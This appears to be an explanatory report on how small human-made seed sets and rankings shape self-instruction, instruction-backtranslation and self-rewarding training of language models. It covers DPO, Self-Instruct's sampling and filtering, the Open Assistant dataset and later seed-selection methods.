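# Human seed examples and rankings in self-instruction and self-rewarding training

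## What a human seed set is and where it enters training

A human seed set is a small body of examples or rankings, made by people, from which a language model's training process generates most of its own data. Methods that use seed sets appeared between 2022 and 2024, largely because human data was in short supply. Teaching a model to follow instructions ordinarily takes many human-written answers, or human comparisons between answers. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, call such data expensive to create and often proprietary. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, turned to self-generated data because high-quality annotation is hard to scale. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that the size and quality of human preference data limit how good the trained model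 can become. When a process starts from a few thousand human examples and generates the rest, most of the deliberate human judgement enters through those examples, and a quirk in them can spread into whatever follows.

### Base models, demonstrations and preferences

The starting point is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Such a model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush and continued with stray facts about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

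Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of that further training. The trainer collects demonstrations, each an instruction paired with a good response, and adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to each successive token (a word or fragment of a word) of the response. A preference pair consists of an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected response, so it also gives the model a worse answer to learn from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. People who rank several responses produce several pairs at once. For example, a ranking of three responses yields three pairs.

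Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way of training on such pairs. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards from it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, can replace both steps:

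$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of preference pairs over which $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The model in training assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to response $y$ after instruction $x$, and the reference model assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The quantity $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so it is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less likely. The logistic function $\sigma$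 maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference.

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' underlying rewards. The ideal language model maximizes average reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. Solving for a response's reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the ideal model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the instruction. This term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$.

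At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $s$ is zero for both responses and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. The loss therefore still pushes the model substantially to move further. With a larger $\beta$, the same change in probabilities lowers the loss more, and the push weakens sooner. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

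The DPO loss does not depend on who chose $y_w$ over $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues had human labellers in mind, but a model can make the choice instead, and self-rewarding training relies on this.

### Models as judges, and the win rate

A model serves as a judge when it is prompted to score one or more responses to an instruction or to choose between them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provided early evidence for this practice, reporting that strong models' judgments matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. In this field, judges can now produce the preference pairs inside a training loop, and they are also used after training to measure whether the model has improved.

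The usual measure is the win rate, the share of test instructions on which the judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. On AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark with 805 instructions, the judge returns a probability for each comparison, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much length alone can affect the win rate. A GPT-4 model compared with itself scores 50% by construction. When only the requested level of detail changed, its win rate was 22.9% with a prompt for concise answers and 64.3% with a prompt for as much detail as possible.

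Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length between the two responses. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. The same model's win rate then varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public vote by human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Changing response length can still affect the corrected score somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model specially trained to obey length limits scored from 23% to 29% on the corrected measure, depending on the length the experimenters requested.

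Whether current judges still favour longer responses depends on the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair judge should declare a tie. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter response from the share for the longer. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to zero for GPT-4o, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured the shorter response. Formatting had a larger effect in most of the five judges, four of which strongly favoured responses with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the MT-Bench questions and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one, but warns against generalising beyond that set-up. The two results need not conflict, because deliberate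 padding is a harsher test than the ordinary differences in length between answers.

Neither result corrects the older numbers. Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both took their headline win rates from GPT-4's judgments, though both also collected some human comparisons. The risk of misleading win rates is greatest in a loop where a model judges its own training data. If that model rewards length, responses grow longer, and an outside judge that also favors length will rate them as better.

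### What counts as a seed set

A seed set is human-made data that shapes a much larger set of data generated from it. In instruction backtranslation, researchers used 3,200 seed pairs to generate instructions for 502,133 passages of web text, and their strictest filter kept 41,821 of those passages. For the first self-rewarding model, Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 examples of judging, and trained on 10,906 generated preference pairs over two rounds, little more than twice the size of the seed set. But each pair came from four sampled responses, each scored three times, so the process generated at least 43,000 responses and 130,000 scores.

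A small set of human examples is a seed only if it is used to generate more training data. LIMA, a model from 2023, learned from 1,000 manually selected demonstrations, fewer than either of those seeds, but no further data was generated from them, so they are a small human training set. Li and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's chat model of the time, used a full-scale collection of 1.4 million human-annotated examples, hundreds of times as many as in either seed.

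Distillation instead trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Several open chat models of 2023 were trained this way on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The student can gain abilities that were in neither the human examples nor its own base model, so Li and colleagues rank distilled and non-distilled models separately. A written list of principles is another kind of human input. It describes a good answer in general terms and leaves a model to apply the description to cases, whereas a seed set supplies cases without stating the general rule. The two are often used together. For example, the judging prompt of Yuan and colleagues contains a five-point scale in plain English, and human rankings from the seed set help teach the model how to use it.

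Training methods use human seed data in four ways. Self-Instruct puts seed examples in a prompt, and the model writes new tasks similar to them. Instruction backtranslation uses seeds to train a model to label existing passages with the instructions they would answer. Self-rewarding training uses human rankings to teach the model to judge responses, including its own. Self-play fine-tuning keeps human demonstrations as a fixed target and trains the model to produce responses that resemble them.

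### The Open Assistant dataset

Instruction backtranslation and the first self-rewarding model drew their seeds from the same public collection, which more than 13,500 volunteers built through a website in 2023. Kilcher and colleagues report that it contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form conversation trees. One volunteer writes an opening request, others write alternative replies to it, and each reply can have its own follow-up questions, so any path down from the opening request reads as a conversation. Of the 66,497 trees, 10,968 were complete, and most of the rest contained only an opening request with no replies yet.

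Volunteers also ranked replies to the same message, following guidelines that put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. The project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method from voting theory, which counts how many people preferred each reply to each other reply, accepts the strongest majorities first, and skips any that would create a cycle. If two people rank A above B above C and a third ranks B above A above C, the merged order is A, B, C, and A receives rank 0, the best. Both research teams took 3,200 English replies with rank 0, all from the first turn of a conversation.

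Rank 0 means only that a reply was ranked above the others for the same instruction. In the evaluation set that Yuan and colleagues made from the same rankings, each instruction had 2.85 ranked responses on average, so the top reply had typically beaten one or two others. The collection process also encouraged certain styles. The guidelines told rankers to ignore length, but the page for writing replies showed a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages. The guidelines also asked writers to use Markdown formatting, and rankers to mark down replies that were hard to read without it. A model trained on this seed set may therefore learn some of the preferences that later studies measured as bias in judges.

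Kilcher and colleagues report that the volunteers were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. These figures appear to come from 270 answers to a survey on the project's Discord channel, about 2% of the contributors, and the people most active there were the most likely to reply. A small number of heavy users wrote a sizeable share of the messages. OpenAssistant's dataset card lists 71,956 messages in English and 43,061 in Spanish, together about 71% of the total. Choosing English seeds left out the Spanish speakers' work.

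The collection also includes 8,576 messages labelled as synthetic. The sample record on the card has both that label and rank 0, so selecting by rank alone may not exclude machine-written text. Moderators searched for ChatGPT's stock phrases and banned people who pasted in its answers, but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text probably got through. A later edition, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, holds 208,584 messages gathered up to November 2023. LAION, which hosts the project's pages, describes it as the final published dataset.

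### Declared seed and hidden human input

A paper's declared seed is the number of seed examples it reports. Other human work enters the same pipeline without being included in that number. This report calls it hidden human input, although researchers usually disclose it when they describe their methods. The most general kind is pretraining text. Every base model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including questions with answers and reviews with verdicts, before researchers give it any seed examples. In instruction backtranslation, human text enters a second time, because the responses in the generated pairs are passages that people wrote for the web. The model writes the instructions and selects which pairs to keep.

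Helper models are the other main channel for human input. The self-rewarding model wrote and scored its own responses, but in the main experiments Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat 70B to write the new instructions. Li and colleagues report that this helper was trained on 1.4 million human-annotated examples, about 290 times the declared seed of 4,830. Its influence was narrower than that ratio suggests, because it wrote only the instructions and did not write or score the responses. Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2, a proprietary Anthropic model, to compare successive versions during training and help decide when to stop. They report that the model in training can write the instructions itself, which would remove the need for Llama 2-Chat but not change Claude 2's role.

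## Seed tasks as examples in a prompt

A base model given a numbered list of tasks tends to continue it with more tasks. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) built a training method on this tendency in *Self-Instruct*. They prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, with short lists of mostly human-written tasks. GPT-3 added new tasks and then wrote answers to them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these tasks and answers. Prompting GPT-3 with the seed tasks doesn't change its parameters, so the seeds affect the fine-tuned model mainly through the new tasks GPT-3 writes in response.

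### How Self-Instruct generates its data

The seed set held 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. An instance consists of an output and, if needed, an input. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the tasks without consulting existing datasets, and aimed for varied and interesting uses of a language model. Twenty-five were classification tasks, whose answers come from a small set of labels.

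For each prompt, a program randomly draws six seed instructions and, to add variety, two that GPT-3 has already written. It numbers the eight under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and adds "Task 9:" for GPT-3 to continue. GPT-3 is stopped before writing Task 16, if not earlier, so one prompt yields at most seven new instructions.

Because the quota is fixed, each seed has a 6 in 175 chance, or 3.4%, of appearing in any prompt, in every round. Seeds fill 75% of the example slots. If the program had drawn its examples evenly from the final pool of about 52,000 instructions, seeds would have filled about 0.3% of the slots, and only about one prompt in 38 would have contained at least one seed. By the end of generation, a given seed is about 900 times as likely to appear in a prompt as a given generated instruction. Any pattern the seeds share, such as a common phrasing, therefore keeps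 appearing in prompts throughout generation.

GPT-3 next decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task. Its few-shot prompt contains solved examples from the seed set, with 12 classification instructions and 19 others, each answered "Yes" or "No". The decision determines the order in which GPT-3 writes the task's instances. For most tasks it works input-first, writing an input that suits the instruction and then the output. This order produced lopsided data for classification tasks. Given an instruction to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so nearly every example would have had the same label. The researchers therefore used an output-first order for these tasks, in which GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one.

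The prompts for writing instances also contain worked seed tasks, which are the same every time. GPT-3 therefore gets human examples of both instructions and finished answers.

### The similarity filter

A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L is a measure of shared wording that researchers first used to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. In its usual balanced form, it is

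$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words, and $\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0.

One of the seeds is "Sort the given list ascendingly". The instruction "Sort the given list descendingly" is also five words long and shares four of them with the seed, so the overlap is 0.8. The filter rejects it, although the result would be in the opposite order. "Arrange these numbers from smallest to largest" passes because it has no words in common with the seed, although the task is much the same. The filter therefore enforces variety in wording, and it enforces variety in tasks only to the extent that wording and task vary together.

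Simpler rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. They also remove duplicate instances, instances with the same input but conflicting outputs, and instances whose output just repeats the input.

### What the method achieved

The process produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each seed, and 82,439 instances. Generating the data cost around $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost another $338.

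One of the researchers then audited 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each. 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, and only 58% had an acceptable output. 54% met all three criteria, a figure that could be off by about seven points either way. In one failure, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code. GPT-3 was evidently much better at generating tasks than at carrying them out, and much of the later work on this method concerns that gap.

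Training on the data nonetheless greatly improved GPT-3. Its ROUGE-L score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on the 119 unseen test tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of language-processing tasks with written definitions. InstructGPT-001, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the data behind T0, a public model whose training set required a lot of human labelling, scored 37.9.

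GPT-3 probably learned less than the 33-point rise suggests. Before training, it often produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, which greatly lowers a score based on overlap. T5-LM, an untuned model about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7 on the same test. Much of the improvement likely came from learning to answer the question and then stop. Comparing the trained model with InstructGPT-001 is more informative, since both had learned to do that.

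For a test closer to everyday use, some of the researchers wrote 252 further instructions on subjects such as email, social media and programming. Two of them rated the models' anonymised responses on a four-level scale. If responses with minor flaws count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5% of InstructGPT-001 and did far better than GPT-3 models trained on public human-made datasets. OpenAI's newer versions, InstructGPT-002 and InstructGPT-003, remained clearly ahead. The raters agreed well on which responses were acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75. However, people from the same research group wrote the seeds, wrote the test instructions and rated the responses. The seeds were also somewhat closer in wording to these instructions than to the benchmark. The average ROUGE-L to the nearest match was 0.34 for these instructions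 and 0.21 for the benchmark. This may have helped the Self-Instruct model a little.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data, the smallest of which was the 175 seeds alone. The human ratings improved with more data but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. On *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the gains levelled off after several hundred. But when InstructGPT-003 rewrote every output and left the instructions and inputs unchanged, the model trained on the new version did 10% better in the human evaluation.

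### What comes from the seeds and what from the base model

Wang and colleagues expected the seeds to encourage variety and demonstrate correct ways of solving a task. If the prompt contains coding tasks, for instance, GPT-3 is more likely to propose others, and a worked example containing code shows how to answer them. The seeds also show what counts as a task, which in this dataset is a short, self-contained request in English with an optional input and a finite output. Generated instructions average 16 words and outputs average 19.

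The knowledge in the answers comes from GPT-3's pretraining, and many of the topics seem to as well. Many generated instructions shared little wording with even the most similar seed. Classification tasks also grew from 14% of the seeds to 22% of the generated instructions, as sorted by GPT-3 itself.

The credit is hard to divide more precisely because all the generation started from one seed set. The early plateau on *Super-NaturalInstructions* fits the idea that a few hundred examples are enough to convey a format. Other evidence is ambiguous. For the instruction "Generate a random password with at least 6 characters", GPT-3 wrote a Python function instead of a password. It may have learned to do this from code in the seeds or in its pretraining text.

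*Unnatural Instructions* (2022), which appeared in the same month, took its seeds from *Super-NaturalInstructions* and, as Wang and colleagues note, obtained a different distribution of tasks. But it also used a different generator, InstructGPT-002, so the difference cannot be attributed to the seeds alone. Models trained on its data could outperform models trained on manually annotated datasets on several benchmarks. In further tests, weaker generators without instruction training still wrote useful instructions but could have trouble with the outputs, much as GPT-3 had in the audit.

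### From self-generation to distillation

In Self-Instruct, a model learns from data it generated itself. For *Alpaca* (2023), Stanford CRFM researchers reused the 175 seeds but put them in prompts for text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues call InstructGPT-003. They then trained a different model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on 52,000 of the resulting demonstrations.

Using text-davinci-003 as the generator turned the method into distillation. A stronger generator solves much of the problem that the audit had exposed, as the 10% gain from rewritten outputs had already suggested. Unlike the helper model of Yuan and colleagues, Alpaca's generator wrote the responses as well as the instructions. OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, so its annotators' judgement influenced every answer used to train LLaMA, and the 175 seed tasks represent a much smaller part of the human input.

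Most later work on seed prompts follows Alpaca in this respect. The results of this work show how seeds affect what a capable generator produces, but are weaker evidence about what a base model can teach itself.

### Rare tasks, large models and bias

Wang and colleagues worried that, because language models do best on what is common in their training text, the gains from their method might favour common tasks and leave the model brittle when an instruction is unusual. The seeds could offset this, but only in the areas they cover. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists limited variety, inherited from the seeds, as a frequent weakness of Self-Instruct and its successors. Some methods avoid this by using no human seeds (discussed in a later section), though *QAQ* (2026) describes their data as diverse but very noisy.

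Another way is to look for rare seeds deliberately. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) uses a language model to tag the topics and skills in a large pool of existing instructions. It selects as seeds all instructions with at least one tag that occurs fewer than 200 times, and a random 30% of those with tags that occur between 200 and 500 times. It also adds the 50,000 instructions on which fine-tuning had reduced the model's loss the least, since these are presumably the hardest to learn. The resulting seed set is far larger than 175 tasks written by one laboratory, but this method can only find rare tasks that somebody has already put into a dataset.

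One concern was that Self-Instruct might work only for people who could afford a large model. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, compared models of about 8 billion parameters with models of about 70 billion from the same families. In the experiment closest to Self-Instruct, each model expanded a small set of handwritten instructions. Llama-3-8B then scored 46.2 on FollowBench, a test of instructions with growing numbers of constraints, after training on the smaller model's instructions, and 37.4 after training on the larger model's. Qwen-2.5-7B, however, did marginally better with the larger model's instructions, at 62.3 against 61.7.

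Hui and colleagues attribute the result to the larger models following the prompt more closely and putting more of their probability on the most likely next token, which makes their instructions less varied. Small models can also make instructions too hard. When Hui and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model make Alpaca's instructions harder over three rounds, a grader rated nearly 70% of the final versions "very hard", and a model trained on the third round's data became worse at following instructions and writing code.

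This addresses only half of the original concern. All the generators compared were already instruction-tuned, unlike GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, and the same large model wrote the responses for both sides. A small model may be enough to propose tasks, but writing good answers still takes a stronger one.

The remaining worry was that repeated generation might amplify stereotypes and other social biases. Output-first generation helps correct uneven labels in classification data, but neither it nor a filter that compares wording addresses social biases in the content of the examples.

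### Scoring and replacing seeds

Wang and colleagues kept the same seeds throughout, but Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, revise the seed set during training. They start with the same 175 tasks, prompt GPT-3.5 with three at a time, and train Llama-3-8B on the output.

They criticized Self-Instruct for the quality of its data and for waste. On quality, they cite AlpaGasus, in which ChatGPT selected 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and a model trained on the selection did as well as or better than one trained on the whole set. On waste, they note that Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to obtain 10,000, because the filter discarded about 58%.

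SeDi-Instruct loosens the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, so the filter discards only about 20% of the instructions but lets more near-duplicates through. To limit their effect, SeDi-Instruct sorts instructions into 16 clusters by similarity and builds each training batch from one instruction per cluster.

The program also keeps a score for every seed:

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{\text{instructions kept from prompts that contain } s}{\text{instructions generated from prompts that contain } s}$$

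Suppose GPT-3.5 has generated 25 instructions from prompts containing a certain seed and 21 have survived the filter. The seed's score is 21/25, or 0.84. If the next prompt with this seed yields five instructions and four survive, the score becomes 25/30, or 0.83. The same result counts toward the scores of the other two seeds in the prompt, so a seed's score is weak evidence about that seed in particular until there have been many random draws.

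Generated instructions replace low-scoring seeds. After the first ten training steps, the program picks the batch with the largest gradient norm from every ten steps. The gradient norm measures how strongly a batch would change the model's parameters. Instructions from that batch become seeds if they are not too similar to the existing ones. Self-Instruct reserved six of every eight slots for human tasks, but here a human task remains a seed only while its score stays high enough.

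The lowest-scoring seed tasks include completing a paragraph on financial technology (0.592), writing a regular expression, which is a formal pattern for matching text (0.618), and sorting a list (0.624). The highest-scoring include explaining how a stereotype can cause harm (0.810), explaining thunder (0.809) and writing a recommendation letter (0.801). Kim and colleagues conclude that creative, humanistic seeds may be better at producing diverse data. The gap may also arise because there are few ways to phrase a request to sort a list, so the filter removes more of the results. Varied wording raises the score, so a useful technical task can easily score low.

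The benchmarks show no sign that removing the low scorers hurt technical ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model's score in science and engineering rose from 47.5 with Self-Instruct to 49.3, while its score in the humanities fell from 51.0 to 49.8.

Kim and colleagues report that their method made 36% fewer calls to GPT-3.5 and improved accuracy by 5.2%. The reduction in calls is the more solid result, since the average score across the four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% matches the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 4.6% to 5.4%, a relative gain of 17% but a difference of less than one point. The average advantage grew to about two points when the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the data. The comparison changes the filter, the batches and the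 seeds at once, so it does not show how much replacing the seeds contributed.

Kim and colleagues say they gave little attention to safety. In their case studies, the trained model answered harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own instruction-trained version, refused. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) telling the model to decline such requests prevented the dangerous answers. If no seed shows a refusal, the generator has none to imitate, and a filter for similar wording will not add one.

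### Reasoning about the seeds before writing

The Self-Instruct prompt asks the model for a new task directly. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model analyze the examples first. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model receives two seeds, identifies what they have in common or what makes them difficult, plans a task of similar quality and complexity, and then writes it.

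Their seeds also differ from the original 175. For reasoning tasks they use 893 difficult questions with answers that a program can check. For general instructions they use about 4,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. A filter selected these requests from 20,000. Random pairs from the pool can produce odd combinations, such as storytelling mixed with programming, so Yu and colleagues sort the seeds into eight categories and draw both examples from the same one.

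In the reasoning experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote the questions and answers, and Yu and colleagues trained the base version of the same model on them by reinforcement learning. Averaged over four mathematics and science tests, the base model scored 36.1% before training, 42.7% with ordinary Self-Instruct data and 53.0% with CoT-Self-Instruct data. When the generator reasoned about the answers but not the questions, the score was 49.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement over Self-Instruct came from better answers and the rest from reasoning about the questions. Answers had also been the weaker part in the Self-Instruct audit thirty months earlier, when the generator was far less capable.

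Checking the answers raised the score again. The generator writes an answer while composing the question. The model later answers the finished question several times, and the question stays in the dataset only if the most frequent answer matches the original. The score rose to 57.2% with the 2,926 questions that passed, and to 58.7% with 10,000 such questions.

Training on generated questions also worked better than training on the seeds. Training on the 893 seed questions, with answers from the strong reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave 44.6%, while an equally small set of filtered generated questions gave 54.2%. The filter removes questions that the model cannot answer consistently, so the generated set may have done better because it suited a small model.

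For general instructions, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on preference pairs chosen by a reward model. Here the filter samples many responses to each instruction and rates the instruction by the worst one. The scores below are averages over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder requests, each with two GPT-4 models as judges. Without this training, the model scored 27.1.

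| Source of the instructions | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Human users (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

Ordinary Self-Instruct scored slightly higher than the human requests before filtering and lower afterwards. For a developer who already has good human prompts, the 2022 method may therefore add nothing, and the reasoning step is what makes the generated prompts worth having. Model judges gave these scores, and the generated instructions tended to produce longer responses. Yu and colleagues corrected for length when choosing the preference pairs, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for it, but some of the advantage could still come from style.

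The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CoT-Self-Instruct as an extension of the original method and also covers newer approaches that need no human-written prompts.

### Choosing seeds for a particular model

Self-Instruct draws its seeds at random. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked whether it helps to choose seeds by how difficult they are for the model being trained, called the student. In each round they selected 1,000 seed questions. A stronger model, usually GPT-4o, wrote a new question modelled on each seed and then answered it. They trained the student on everything generated so far and used the updated student to guide the next selection. The experiments covered four sets of mathematical and logical problems, with a different student for each.

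The most reliable rule was also one of the least computationally demanding. The student model answers every seed question, and the program selects the questions for which the student assigned the lowest average probability to the tokens of its own answer, which indicates uncertainty. Random choice needed between 33% and 100% more training data to match the best selection rule on each dataset. Having a large model grade the student's answers took far more computation and usually worked no better. Selection by a reward model did worse than random choice on a number puzzle because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses.

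Two rules for making the selection diverse hardly improved on random choice. This seems to conflict with SeDi-Instruct, which scores seeds by the variety of what they produce, but the settings are quite different. Kessler and colleagues had plenty of seed questions, all of one kind, and wanted the student to master that kind. A narrow selection would do more harm to a general assistant that starts from 175 tasks.

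Kessler and colleagues also measured how closely the generated questions resemble their seeds. Seed sets that were harder for the student produced harder sets of questions, and the median difficulties of the two sets were strongly correlated. The difficulty of a single question was almost unrelated to that of its seed, because the stronger model rephrases, simplifies or complicates each seed. A developer can therefore make a dataset harder by choosing a harder batch of seeds, but cannot count on any one difficult seed to produce a difficult question.

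## Seed pairs that teach a model to label existing text

Self-Instruct's main weakness was the quality of its answers, a problem instruction backtranslation avoids by using text that people have already written as the answers. Li and colleagues assumed that many passages in a large collection of web pages would be good answers to some instruction, and that a model could learn to write those instructions. The name comes from machine translation. Researchers who have plenty of text in the target language but few translations use a model to translate that text back into the source language, then train a translation system on the resulting pairs. In both methods, people wrote the output in each pair and a model generated the input.

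### Two models from the same seed pairs

Li and colleagues used their 3,200 Open Assistant pairs in both directions. With $x$ for an instruction and $y$ for its response, they fine-tuned one copy of a LLaMA base model to predict $x$ from $y$ (the backward model) and another to predict $y$ from $x$ (the forward model):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backward}}=-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{seed}}\log p(x\mid y),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}}=-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{seed}}\log p(y\mid x)$$

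The backward model takes a passage and generates an instruction that the passage might answer. The forward model, an ordinary instruction-following model with very little training, is then prompted to give brief reasoning and a score from 1 to 5 for the instruction and passage. None of the seed pairs is an example of scoring, so the forward model relies on its general training in following instructions to respond to the scoring prompt.

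The scale measures style as much as substance. Text that is vague, off-topic or promotional, or that reads like a forum post, gets a 1. A complete and helpful answer that sounds like a blog gets a 3. An answer gets a 5 only if it looks as if an AI assistant wrote it for the user and has no irrelevant sentences. The criteria do not explicitly include whether the answer is true.

### One passage from start to finish

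One of the web passages is about diamond cuts. It begins with the growing popularity of diamond engagement rings in the Art Deco era, when the round old European cut was the favourite. It then has short sections on the Asscher cut of 1902, the baguette cut (which Cartier reintroduced in 1912) and the emerald cut.

A program extracts such passages from ClueWeb, a crawl of popular web pages, by taking the text under a heading. It keeps passages of 600 to 3,000 characters and drops any that have repetitive sentences or whose heading is navigation text. For the diamond passage, the backward model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." This instruction fits the passage well but not perfectly, because the era's favourite cut appears only in the opening sentence and the passage dates the standardisation of the emerald cut to the 1940s, after Art Deco had peaked. The forward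 model then scores the pair, and if the score is high enough, the pair becomes a demonstration with the unaltered web text as the response to imitate.

The backward model sometimes has to make up a user for a passage to work as a response. It turned an advertisement for a company called Inclusive Sports Coaching into the answer to a request from the company's owner, who wanted advice on what to put in materials for parents. The advertisement is more like those materials than advice about them. Promotional text gets a 1 on the scale, and selection is meant to remove such pairs.

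### Two rounds of selection

In the first round, the forward model trained on the seeds alone scores the 502,133 candidate pairs. The highest-scoring pairs join the seeds as training data for a new forward model, which scores the same candidates again. The second selection and the seeds then train the final model, called Humpback. The backward model does not improve between rounds, so it learns what users might ask only from the seeds and pretraining.

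A threshold of 4 left 195,043 pairs, and the strictest threshold, 4.5, left 41,821, or 8.3% of the candidates. The strictest threshold also brought the instructions closer in length to the seed instructions, which averaged 148 characters. The average was 352 characters among all candidates and 115 among the selected pairs. The selected responses were still much longer than the seed responses, averaging 1,663 characters compared with 1,072.

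Because web passages don't sound like an assistant's replies, Li and colleagues marked the source of every training example with a system prompt. Seed examples carried the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." and web examples carried "Answer with knowledge from web search." At test time they combined the two sentences, which they had never done in training. The win rate against text-davinci-003 was 66.5% with both sentences, 62.7% with the seed sentence alone, and 60.0% for a model trained and tested with neither. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the ordering is plausible but not firmly established.

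### What the selected pairs added

In experiments with the 7B model, training on unselected pairs brought no improvement, however many were used. Training only on selected pairs helped, and more pairs helped more, but it did not outperform training on seed data alone. Combining seeds and selected pairs did clearly better than using either alone. Li and colleagues say this is because the seeds have the form of an assistant's reply, while the web passages widen the range of subjects and kinds of text.

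On AlpacaEval, the 65B Humpback model won 83.71% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. Guanaco 65B won 71.80% after training on 9,000 examples from the same Open Assistant collection, including later turns of the conversations. At 33B, Humpback won 79.84%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on 161,000 Open Assistant examples won 66.52%. But Llama 2 Chat 70B, which used more human annotation, won 92.66%, while Humpback won 87.94% when built on the same base model.

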